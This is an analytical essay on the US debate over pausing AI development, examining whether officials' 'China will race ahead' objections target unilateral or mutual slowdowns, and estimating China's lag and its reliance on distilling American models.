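The restatement test works less well on one more of the administration's arguments. Lowenthal and Freedman report the administration's concern that the freeze resolutions would show the Soviet Union what Congress was likely to accept, and might encourage Moscow to appeal directly to the American public. Nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet government, so on this view a campaign for a mutual freeze could still leave America with worse terms.

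This is a fair concern about negotiating tactics, but how much it matters depends on what the other side wants. By October 1983 the Soviet Union had formally proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations, "under effective verification", and the United States voted against it. Some critics dismissed the offer as propaganda, but the United States never tested it by asking for detailed terms. The same concern applies to campaigners for an AI pause who concentrate on America. But if Krueger is right that China has a greater interest in slowing down, they are pressing the government that needs more persuading.

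## What US officials and commentators have said

Reagan explained his objections to the nuclear freeze in a long speech, so a reader can see what he was arguing against. American officials have mostly discussed an AI slowdown in a sentence or two, often in answer to a reporter, so judging their remarks fairly requires knowing what they were replying to.

### Replies to an American pause

The argument predates Alexander's satire. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published an open letter signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, among others. It called on AI labs to pause some training for six months (PYMNTS, *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop Guardrails for AI*, 2023). On 6 April Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, opposed a pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, *Former Google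 CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, 2023).

At the time, Schmidt chaired an organisation devoted to American competitiveness in AI, but he said that people's concerns about AI's dangers "could be understated". He wanted "everybody" to meet quickly and discuss guardrails. He thought the industry should write the guardrails itself, because too few people in government understood the technology.

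His objection was a fair reply to a proposal that was one-sided in practice. An open letter to "AI labs" can nominally include Chinese labs, but it can't bind anyone, and the companies under most pressure to comply were American. Even so, some of them refused, including Google's parent company.

Schmidt did not say how much China would gain in six months. He said only that "China is very smart" and that Americans needed to "get our act together" (both quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'*). The evidence at the time was mixed. The Chinese company Baidu had just released a chatbot that disappointed investors and cost it $3 billion in market value, but it had since improved the product. China might well have narrowed the gap during a short American pause without coming close to overtaking the US. Schmidt was not discussing a treaty, so anyone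 who quotes him against one today is taking his remark out of context.

Vice President JD Vance gave a more tentative answer two years later. In a New York Times podcast of 21 May 2025, the columnist Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, asked him whether the US government was capable of taking a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he didn't know. Part of the problem, he explained, was "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", in which case Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". (The PRC is the People's Republic of China.)

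Vance's reply is also fair, because Douthat had asked about one government and had himself mentioned the arms race. Vance also said he was unsure about China's behaviour. If China paused too, and Washington could check that it had, his stated worry would largely disappear.

Vance did not ask whether Washington could get China to do that. Instead he said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would. He understood the question, but his answer left this part of it open. He also seems to have thought the risks were real. He told Douthat that the world could "very soon" have no cybersecurity, and that he had read a paper by an earlier guest who predicted disaster from AI.

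### Trump's cancelled order

On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off an executive order on AI a few hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead".

Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, trace the order to fears about cybersecurity. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had alarmed officials enough that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives in April. A push for the government to vet the most powerful models followed. Such vetting would have been domestic oversight, unrelated to any joint slowdown. It would have bound American companies whatever China did, so the lead over China was relevant for Trump to bring up.

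Whether he was right depends on how much the vetting would have slowed the companies down. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Senate adviser, called testing models before release a reasonable idea, but warned that it could greatly reduce innovation and speed. By contrast, Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed regulation often helps companies develop products faster. Much of his evidence comes from research on environmental rules, which may not be a good guide to AI.

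David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", still advises Trump on technology. He said that an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves medicines before companies can sell them) could lose America the race, because it was "only six to nine months ahead" and "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

If his estimate is right, a one-month review before each release would shorten the lead by between a ninth and a sixth. The loss would not grow with every new model if the company could keep training the next one during the review. A six-month review, or one that also stopped training, would be much more serious. So Sacks's objection is reasonable for slow approvals but weaker for quick tests. Trump later signed an order with a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models, which suggests that he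 objected more to the terms of the May order than to any government involvement.

Sacks made a similar case on 17 July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat American systems on several benchmarks. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes him as using the result to argue for a hands-off approach. His argument was again about what America should require of its own companies, so someone could agree with it and still support a treaty that slowed both countries equally.

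### "Whoever wins AI wins"

The question became less clear in September, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His essay proposes both a slowdown among democracies, which China need not join, and an attempt to reach agreements that would include China. A reply to "Amodei's proposal" could therefore be about either one.

On Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, a reporter asked Trump at his golf resort in Ireland whether the industry should slow down or be regulated. He replied that the United States is ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

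The reporter did not say whether China would slow down too, and Trump's one-sentence answer is too short to show which of two objections he meant. He may have meant that China would catch up while America slowed. That objection applies only to a one-sided slowdown. It fails the restatement test because America would still be ahead if both countries stopped. Or he may have meant that America was about to win something and shouldn't stop before it had. That would also count against a joint pause, because America couldn't win while the pause lasted.

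Trump's other reason is easier to classify, because it counts against a joint slowdown as well as a unilateral one. He said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". If the dangers are imaginary, a slowdown has drawbacks and no benefit, whoever joins it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that Trump had dismissed fears of extinction a few days earlier. Trump offered no argument for his claim, and the people he contradicted included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who all had a commercial reason to play down such dangers.

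On 26 September, Trump had just finished a summit with Xi Jinping, which produced little on AI beyond a channel for reporting incidents. As he left the White House, he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". On working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, includes these quotations but not the questions he was answering.

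The remark about opening up is an objection to at least some mutual proposals. Under Plan A, for example, the two countries would share data about their research. If each showed the other everything, the country that was ahead would reveal more than it learned, even if China kept every promise.

The scope of Trump's objection depends on what he meant by "integrate". If he meant joint development, he was rejecting something that none of the main proposals includes. If he meant any inspection, he was rejecting all verified restraint. But inspectors can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing how a model works, so an agreement could be designed to reveal much less than Plan A would.

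Trump's comment on the campaigners comes closer to conflating slowing alone with slowing together with China. "What they wanna do is stop our progress," he said, "because we're leading China by a lot." Amodei, the most prominent of them, does not want to stop American progress, and he wants to keep as much of the lead as he can. Trump's comment better describes the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez. It is wrong as a summary of everyone who wanted to slow AI that month, but he did not say whom he meant by "they".

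### Johnson and Bessent

House Speaker Mike Johnson has made two similar remarks. In the first, which AP reported on 13 September, he accepted that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures", but did not want America to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China". He proposed one big meeting with industry leaders. This is a moderate argument about domestic rules.

In the second statement, on Tuesday 22 September, Johnson reportedly said that there could not be a moratorium without losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Of all the statements here, this comes closest to the mistake that Alexander satirises. Taken literally, it rules out every moratorium, including one that China also observed under inspection, but his reason would not apply to that one.

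But the wording is probably not Johnson's. It comes from *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), which Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reprinted from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which was paraphrasing Reuters. A qualification such as "an American moratorium" could easily have been lost along the way. If Johnson was talking about the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which was before Congress, he was making a fair point about a one-sided measure. The remark is too brief and too indirectly reported to show that he conflated slowing AI alone with slowing it together with China.

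According to the same article, Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. He does not mention a pause, a treaty or any other proposal, so his remarks don't show whether he would object to slowing AI together with China. He did take the risks seriously enough to summon the banks in April.

Global Times used these remarks to argue that both sides of the American debate wanted to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst it quotes, doubts that any company would really slow down, and thinks each hopes its rivals will do so while it carries on. Ma has the same worry about the United States that American hawks have about China, and he has some grounds for it, since Amodei wants tighter export controls on China at the same time as a slowdown. The complaint is weaker against a treaty that would hold American companies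 to the same limit as Chinese ones.

### David Sacks's two replies

Sacks answered Amodei twice in about two days, first in a long post on X and then on CBS News on 14 September. ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quoted the post on 13 September.

Much of the post is about motives. Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were dangerous enough. He argued that slowing down would be good business, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers wanted reliable models anyway. He said that if they insisted on regulation first, he would conclude that they were trying to capture the regulators. He also wrote that "China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, as you know."

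Sacks's sentence is a real objection to mutual restraint, because it gives a reason to think an agreement that includes China is unobtainable. He gave no evidence for it, though his "as you know" is fair, because Amodei had also called a global pause unlikely. But Amodei had listed easier agreements too, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and China could refuse a full pause and still accept one of those. Even if China would refuse them all, offering them would be futile but not dangerous.

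On CBS he said, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead." Asianet Newsable reports the line without the question that led to it. By itself, the line works only as an objection to a one-sided pause, and it would be easy to present it as a real-life example of Alexander's dialogue.

It would be unfair to judge Sacks by the CBS interview alone, which gave only the weaker half of his argument. He had already said publicly that China would not join an agreement, and Asianet Newsable also paraphrased him as saying that China was unlikely to halt its own work. His full argument is that China will refuse, so America would be alone in any pause it entered. That argument is complete, but its conclusion holds only if America has promised to pause whatever China does.

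The more awkward problem for Sacks is that his two replies don't fit together well. In the post, he encouraged the companies that he said were "setting" the frontier to slow down, and he did not make this depend on China. That is one-sided restraint, which he warned against on television. He could fairly reply that two companies trading some power for reliability is very different from a whole country pausing "all development", but the race with China is mostly about the most capable models, and by his own account those two companies build them. Perhaps he was calling their bluff and did not expect them to slow down.

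### *The Perils of Pausing AI*

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, from the conservative news site Washington Free Beacon, is more useful than any of these short remarks because it names two proposals and gives reasons against them. It was probably published in August 2026, since it dates the employees' letter of 28 July to the previous month.

It first considers a suggestion by the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who wants an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and talks with China on joint safety principles. Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. The Washington Free Beacon makes four arguments against copying it:

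- Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the treaty was ratified, and others may follow.
- American power did more than the treaty to stop the spread. Allies such as Japan and South Korea went without the bomb because they expected America to defend them, and Washington can't offer the right kind of guarantee for AI.
- It is too late, because Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model to attack Taiwanese government websites.
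- No sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools and hope that somebody else would punish an attacker.

All four objections pass the restatement test. Each is a claim that a treaty would fail even if America found partners for it, so supporters of mutual restraint have to answer them.

The count of new nuclear states includes both countries that broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty and countries that never joined it. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, while North Korea joined and later left. So the record mainly shows that a treaty doesn't restrain countries that refuse it, which matters less for an agreement between the two countries that have most of the world's AI hardware. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century could also count as a success, depending on how many there would have been without the treaty.

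The argument about guarantees is better. If American protection made the NPT work, nothing similar is available for China, which America does not protect. But a joint limit on frontier AI would offer China something else, because it would restrain America too, whereas the NPT let the United States keep its nuclear weapons while Japan went without. It is uncertain whether Beijing would find that attractive enough, and we can't tell from the NPT's history because its members were never offered such a deal.

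The last two arguments apply to a treaty meant to keep hacking tools out of circulation. They are weaker against a limit on training more capable systems. Such a limit would leave existing models in place, but it could slow the arrival of more dangerous ones, and governments could keep using the models they already had to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

The article also argues that the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, which would ban building more AI computing power in the United States and prohibit related exports, would let other countries surpass America's leading companies. It ends, "Unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack."

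The article's closing line is accurate in context because it directly follows the passage on the bill, which would restrict American construction whatever China did. A hurried reader might apply the line to both proposals, because the headline and subtitle treat them as one movement. It would conflate the two only if somebody used it against Mallaby's treaty, for which the article has separate arguments.

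### The unspoken premise

The most charitable reading of the short remarks is that the speakers assume China would refuse to pause. On this reading, "if we pause, they will race ahead" means "China will never agree to pause, so we could only pause alone".

The evidence for this is decent in Sacks's case, since he stated the missing premise the day before. Amodei's comments support it too. He has called the rivalry between the US and China the hardest dilemma for any speed limit and said an agreement would need very strict checks that might take years to build, according to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. If the best-known advocate of pacing is this doubtful, a critic can reasonably assume that an agreement with China is unlikely.

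The reading fits Trump less well. On 26 September, having just spent three days with Xi, he said that he did not want to cooperate because America was ahead. He did not say that China would refuse, though he had an obvious opportunity to. His objection concerns American interests, so it would stand even if Xi were eager to sign, and evidence of Chinese willingness would not answer it.

None of these speakers says that China would sign an agreement and secretly break it, though this is probably the most serious objection to a mutual pause and the first one *Silly* discusses. They may take this premise for granted as well. But refusal and cheating call for different replies, and a listener who hears only that China will race ahead can't tell which one to ask about. Charity is a good reason not to accuse a speaker of confusion, but the speaker still hasn't given evidence that China would refuse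 or cheat.

### How common is the mistake?

Counting the article's two targets separately, there are eleven main statements to classify:

| Statement | What it answered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 6 April 2023 | Letter asking labs to pause for six months | Fair reply to a pause that was one-sided in practice |
| Vance, 21 May 2025 | Whether the US government could take a pause | Fair reply to a one-sided question |
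| Trump, 21 May 2026 | Draft order on vetting models | Fair kind of reply to domestic oversight |
| Washington Free Beacon, on the bill | A ban on new American computing power | Fair reply to a one-sided proposal |
| Washington Free Beacon, on the treaty | An AI version of the NPT | Real objection to mutual restraint |
| Sacks on X, September 2026 | Amodei's and Altman's call for pacing | Real objection to mutual restraint |
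| Trump, 26 September 2026 | Cooperation with China, exact question unreported | Real objection to mutual restraint |
| Trump, 13 September 2026 | Whether the industry should slow down | Too brief to tell |
| Sacks on CBS, 14 September 2026 | Question unreported | Too brief alone, though his post supplies a premise |
| Johnson, 22 September 2026 | An unspecified moratorium | Too brief to tell, closest to conflation |
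| Bessent, September 2026 | Question unreported | Too brief to tell |

None of the eleven is a clear case of conflating slowing AI alone with slowing it together with China. Supporters of a pause should therefore be more careful about making that accusation, at least against these people. In the three cases that were plainly about an agreement with China, the speaker or writer gave a reason that applied to such an agreement.

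This is much too little evidence to show that the mistake is rare. The four replies to one-sided proposals don't count either way, because there was no mutual proposal to mistake for a one-sided one. Of the remaining seven statements, four are unclear. If all four were confused, the share would be four in seven, and if none were, it would be zero. The three clear cases are also weak evidence, because even if half of all such replies were confused, three unconfused ones in a row would turn up one time in eight.

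The eleven remarks are also not a random sample, because they come from prominent people whose comments about China made the news. News reports tend to quote the striking sentence and leave out the question before it. Alexander's complaint is about debates on pausing AI in general, most of which take place online or in conversation. A senator's staff or a stranger on X may argue quite differently from the Vice President.

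Abiri describes officials and companies on several continents using the AI race as a reason to drop safety rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, for example, warned Congress that America would otherwise lose to China, and OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri is a critic collecting examples, so he can't say how often people argue this way, and most of his examples concern domestic regulation, where the argument is at least relevant. Still, they suggest one way the confusion could arise. A politician who has spent years saying "we'll lose to China" about American rules may keep saying it out of habit when somebody proposes a treaty.

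Interviewers could find out more easily than researchers whether a speaker's objection also applies to a joint pause. Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could take a pause, and the reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Neither interviewer said what China would be doing in the meantime. A better question would be, "Would you support a pause if China paused too, and American inspectors could check?" A speaker who still replied that China would race ahead, but could not explain how, would be making Alexander's mistake.

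## When a slowdown really is one-sided

In Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause promises to criticise anyone who demands a unilateral one just as hard as the opponent does. PauseAI, which calls for immediate national pauses, fits that description, as do a United States senator and the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A Alexander contributed to. "China will race ahead" is a fair objection to their proposals, though the evidence suggests that it is weaker than it sounds.

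### The data-centre moratorium

Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States from the day it became law. The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers and kept data centres from raising electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

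The bill has no expiry date and does not make the American limit depend on what China does, so it is one-sided by the restatement test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, has the same terms.

The bill's only provision about other countries would forbid exporting chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. A country that passed such laws could buy American chips, but that wouldn't lift the moratorium in America. Read strictly, the export ban would also cut off allies whose laws don't, for instance, require union jobs at data centres.

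Even so, the export ban gives the bill's supporters part of an answer to the hawks, because it would slow China too. America has about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. If American capacity stood still and China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in a little over two years. Without American chips, China would probably take longer. But a moratorium with no end date eventually erases any lead, so the hawks' objection is still a good one.

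The bill's findings quote two AI company heads in support of a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support one if he knew that other countries and companies would also pause. Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both were describing mutual restraint, but the bill cites them in favour of a one-sided measure. This is the reverse of the confusion Alexander describes, in which hawks use objections to a one-sided slowdown against a mutual one, and it makes the hawks' mistake easier to forgive.

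Alexander could reply that the bill is not really a pause, since companies could still train models in existing data centres. That is true, although a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Alexander could also say that the bill has little support. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. But Sanders has asked for more than the bill contains. The Washington Free Beacon reports that he demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "pause AI development" and threatened action in the Senate if they did not. The report mentions no condition about China.

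### American rules first

The AI Futures Project has a more careful plan. It would prefer an agreement with China, but in *How to pace the US frontier* it recommends starting with American law, and keeping to it for a time even if China does not follow. It suggests four kinds of rule, roughly in order of difficulty:

- A temporary pause, in which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
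- A fixed division of computing power, with at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
- A rule that companies may use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate.

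The group wants companies to adopt either the second or the third, not both. It is confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile today.

Alexander knew of such ideas well before he wrote his satire. His Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, about a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and waits slightly less time than its rivals need to catch up. If China is two years behind, the pause lasts a little under two years. He noted that a single leading company could in theory do this without any agreement, and that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar.

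His claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is therefore too strong. After readers complained, he defended a narrower claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, writing that the debate had mostly failed to get past people falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral. He is right that it doesn't have to be. But quite a few people would accept a one-sided slowdown as a first step or a fallback, and a critic who objects to that has not misunderstood them.

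### How a mutual proposal can become one-sided

Proposals for mutual and one-sided slowdowns can be close to each other. The 2023 open letter that Eric Schmidt opposed called for a verifiable pause that would "include all key actors" and, if that could not happen quickly, for governments to impose a moratorium. The pause was meant to be mutual, but a government could impose a moratorium by itself.

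The same thing could happen slowly in Congress. Suppose it passes a law limiting American training runs while diplomats try to negotiate an identical limit for China. Most members intend the law as a first step. Then the talks stall over inspections, but the law stays in force because repealing it would take another vote, and by now an agency enforces it and some voters like it. The United States is then restraining itself alone, which few of the law's supporters wanted.

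The early law may even help cause the stall. China would most like America to hold back while China does not. If America has already held back unconditionally, China has that outcome without signing anything. The campaign for an agreement could also further convince the Chinese government that advanced AI is worth racing for, just as America slows down.

This risk belongs in the break-even condition for an agreement. Let q be the probability that talks fail and the American limit stays in force. The United States then ends up restraining itself alone in two ways, so the condition becomes

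p(C − R) > (u + q)(R − S)

With S at −10 and a 5 percent chance of an unanswered breach, the agreement needed about a 37 percent chance of holding. Adding a 5 percent chance of getting stuck raises that to about 73 percent. This treats getting stuck as being as bad as an unanswered breach, which is probably too pessimistic. A secret breach may go unnoticed until it is too late, whereas everyone can see an American law that has outlived its purpose, and Congress can repeal it.

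It is unclear whether Congress would lift a limit in time. Two participants in the 2023 debate feared opposite mistakes. Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and several bans on genetic engineering. Nora Belrose expected pressure to lift a pause to grow as other countries caught up, which would make it hard to lift gradually and could lead to a sudden, dangerous jump in capabilities. Both could be right at different times, since a limit might survive for years while the Chinese threat seemed distant and then collapse within weeks after an impressive Chinese release.

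### Three safeguards

A *conditional trigger* is the most direct protection. The American limit takes effect only when China's does, or only after the president certifies that it has. Until then, the limit doesn't slow America. But the president may certify a Chinese law that goes unenforced. A conditional law also gives up whatever America might gain by moving first, including the chance that China would follow its example. If the trigger also requires AI to reach a certain level, like the red lines that Alexander suggests, governments may argue about whether it has. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

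An *expiry date* caps the loss. If a limit lapses after six months unless Congress renews it, the slowdown ends when Congress does nothing, whereas under Sanders's bill it would continue. But six months is a large part of a seven-month lead. China could wait for the date, or Congress could renew the limit out of habit. Companies might also stockpile chips and training data during the pause and then advance rapidly once it ended. Alexander's 2023 account gives this as an objection to any short pause, since the world would be back where it started, except that China would be closer.

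With an *automatic restart*, the limit stays until Chinese models come within a set distance of American ones, then lifts without a new vote. The AI Futures Project has a looser version, in which America relaxes its limits if China accelerates and speeds up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. An automatic restart works well if China races openly, but a secret Chinese model would not trigger it. Companies also might not regain full speed on the day the limit lifts. The restart would come when the race was closest, which is probably when companies would be least careful.

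A sensible law would combine the three. Mild limits could start at once with an expiry date, and severe ones could wait until China accepts similar limits. The size of America's lead over China matters for all three, and none of them protects America if it misjudges that lead.

### How far behind is China?

In late 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published the most direct attempt to work out what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down alone. Its analysis starts from the estimate that China is about 6–7 months behind America, and would be about 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely.

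The first number comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that compares models by combining their results on many tests. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The second number is based on computing power. The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. (The five-to-one ratio compares whole countries.) IFP calculates that this advantage should give America a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates that China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk thinks China recovers a little more through other kinds of copying.

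These figures are best treated as rough. IFP had to rely on little evidence, such as experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk says that other estimates vary a good deal. ChinaTalk also thinks that Epoch AI's method understates the American lead by about two months, because American companies often hold back their best models for a while before release. ChinaTalk's headline numbers leave out this adjustment, which would put China about nine months behind.

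These figures also measure the past. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a "gap" can mean how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Most published figures measure the first. A decision to stop depends on the second, the catch-up time, which is a forecast and more uncertain.

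| Who | How far behind China is | Without American work to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months behind |
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | About a year to catch up if America halted |

The figures in the last column measure different things. ChinaTalk's figure is how far behind China would be if it had to work independently. The AI Futures Project's estimate is a catch-up time, and it is close to the 12 months that Gan assumes.

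### Why a follower slows when the leader does

Frontier companies have no better model to copy. They increasingly depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries difficult tasks and learns from what works. This takes a lot of computing power. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their computing power for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

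A follower can skip much of this work by collecting the finished model's answers and training on them. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The same method works on a competitor's model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

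ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. The term covers more than distillation. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less, and can read about tested techniques or steal them. Even knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

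If the leader slows down, this supply of new models and tested ideas shrinks, and the follower has to run more of its own experiments with far less computing power. Copying may also be a poor way to take the lead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. In the report's paraphrase, copying Anthropic's Claude could at best keep closing the gap, and Claude would be "difficult to truly surpass."

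Chinese companies would not slow down immediately, though. If American companies stopped tomorrow, their current models would still be on sale, and Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they caught up. China's dependence on American work is therefore better evidence that it would struggle to overtake the US after such a stop than that it would fail to catch up.

### Limiting computing power and delaying releases

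ChinaTalk applies its estimates to two kinds of American rule and gets different results.

If the rules limited what companies can use, such as their computing power or the AI that helps with their research, America would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability requires multiplying the computing power, so a cut in computing power shrinks the lead by proportionally less. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, and if those are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three. If American companies gave up half of their computing power for development, they would lose about three months of lead.

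By the same arithmetic, a severe limit, such as a cut to a tenth, would erase about 11 of the 13 months, even before counting what China gains by copying. The AI Futures Project's second option leaves only 5 percent of a company's computing power for capabilities, which could be a cut on this scale, depending on how much the company uses for capabilities now. ChinaTalk's finding is therefore stronger support for moderate limits than for this option.

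The other kind of rule makes companies test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real American lead and perhaps widen it. Suppose copying American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese companies then get new models to learn from about six months later, while American companies keep improving their own. The gap would look smaller to the public, which would be comparing Chinese models with older American ones. American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of the money would go to Chinese competitors.

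However, delaying releases does the least to reduce the danger that worries Amodei. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. A company could keep its newest model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

The AI Futures Project's third option does the opposite. If companies have to wait nine months before using a model in their own research, the public will probably get the model first, and Chinese companies can start copying it straight away. A plan that does very well at protecting the lead may therefore do badly at slowing down self-improving AI, and vice versa.

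### A partial test

In late 2026 American companies and the US government made copying harder without slowing American AI. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up their efforts to detect distillation and moved to close a loophole, found in August, that had let Chinese companies see their models' full reasoning. Anthropic said early evidence suggested its measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90–99 percent. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

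Some Chinese companies soon had trouble. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, which an unnamed source blamed partly on the measures against distillation. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access to overseas chips provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power, and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

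This is decent evidence that Chinese companies depend on American models and chips, but it covers only a few weeks and comes largely from anonymous sources. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and Z.AI released a smaller improvement in the meantime. Any delay also has two possible causes, since distillation and computing power fell at the same time. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan says that less distillation mainly delays improvements to existing models, while less computing power delays the large training runs behind new ones.

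If the measures keep working, China would fall further behind, giving America more room to slow down. But China would also lose less when America stops making better models, because it could no longer copy them. A supporter of American rules therefore can't claim the full benefit of both the larger lead and the slowdown's effect on China.

### The case for going first, and the case against

The AI Futures Project gives four main reasons to start with American rules. First, China may follow, since it also wants AI to develop safely. Second, if China does not follow, America gains experience that it could use in a later agreement. Third, China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, and America could resume before then. Fourth, American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race to build superhuman AI, China may steal it soon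 afterwards, so a company that slows down and improves its security might end up with a larger lead.

To illustrate what the time is worth, the group imagines that assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed, and at about 40 percent with limits that still keep America ahead of China. These numbers are hypothetical. If they were even roughly right, an American security hawk would also have reason to want the limits, because an AI takeover would be a defeat for America too.

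The argument about theft seems the strongest because it starts from the hawk's own concern about staying ahead. A lead in capability is of little use if the rival can steal the result. But this is mainly an argument for better security, which a hawk can support without slowing AI development.

Critics have good replies to the rest. The lead may be small. At the lower end of Epoch AI's range, a four-month pause would use it up, and nobody would know for certain that it had until the next Chinese model appeared. China's dependence may also be smaller than ChinaTalk thinks. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) agrees that training on frontier models' outputs is useful, but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing access would not slow that progress substantially. Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's leading AI researchers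 are of Chinese origin.

Blocking distillation is fully effective only if it works against every Chinese company. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one of them has copied an American model's abilities, the others can learn from the copy. Over time, losing access may also push Chinese companies to become independent. VOA reports that Z.AI and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can handle long training runs.

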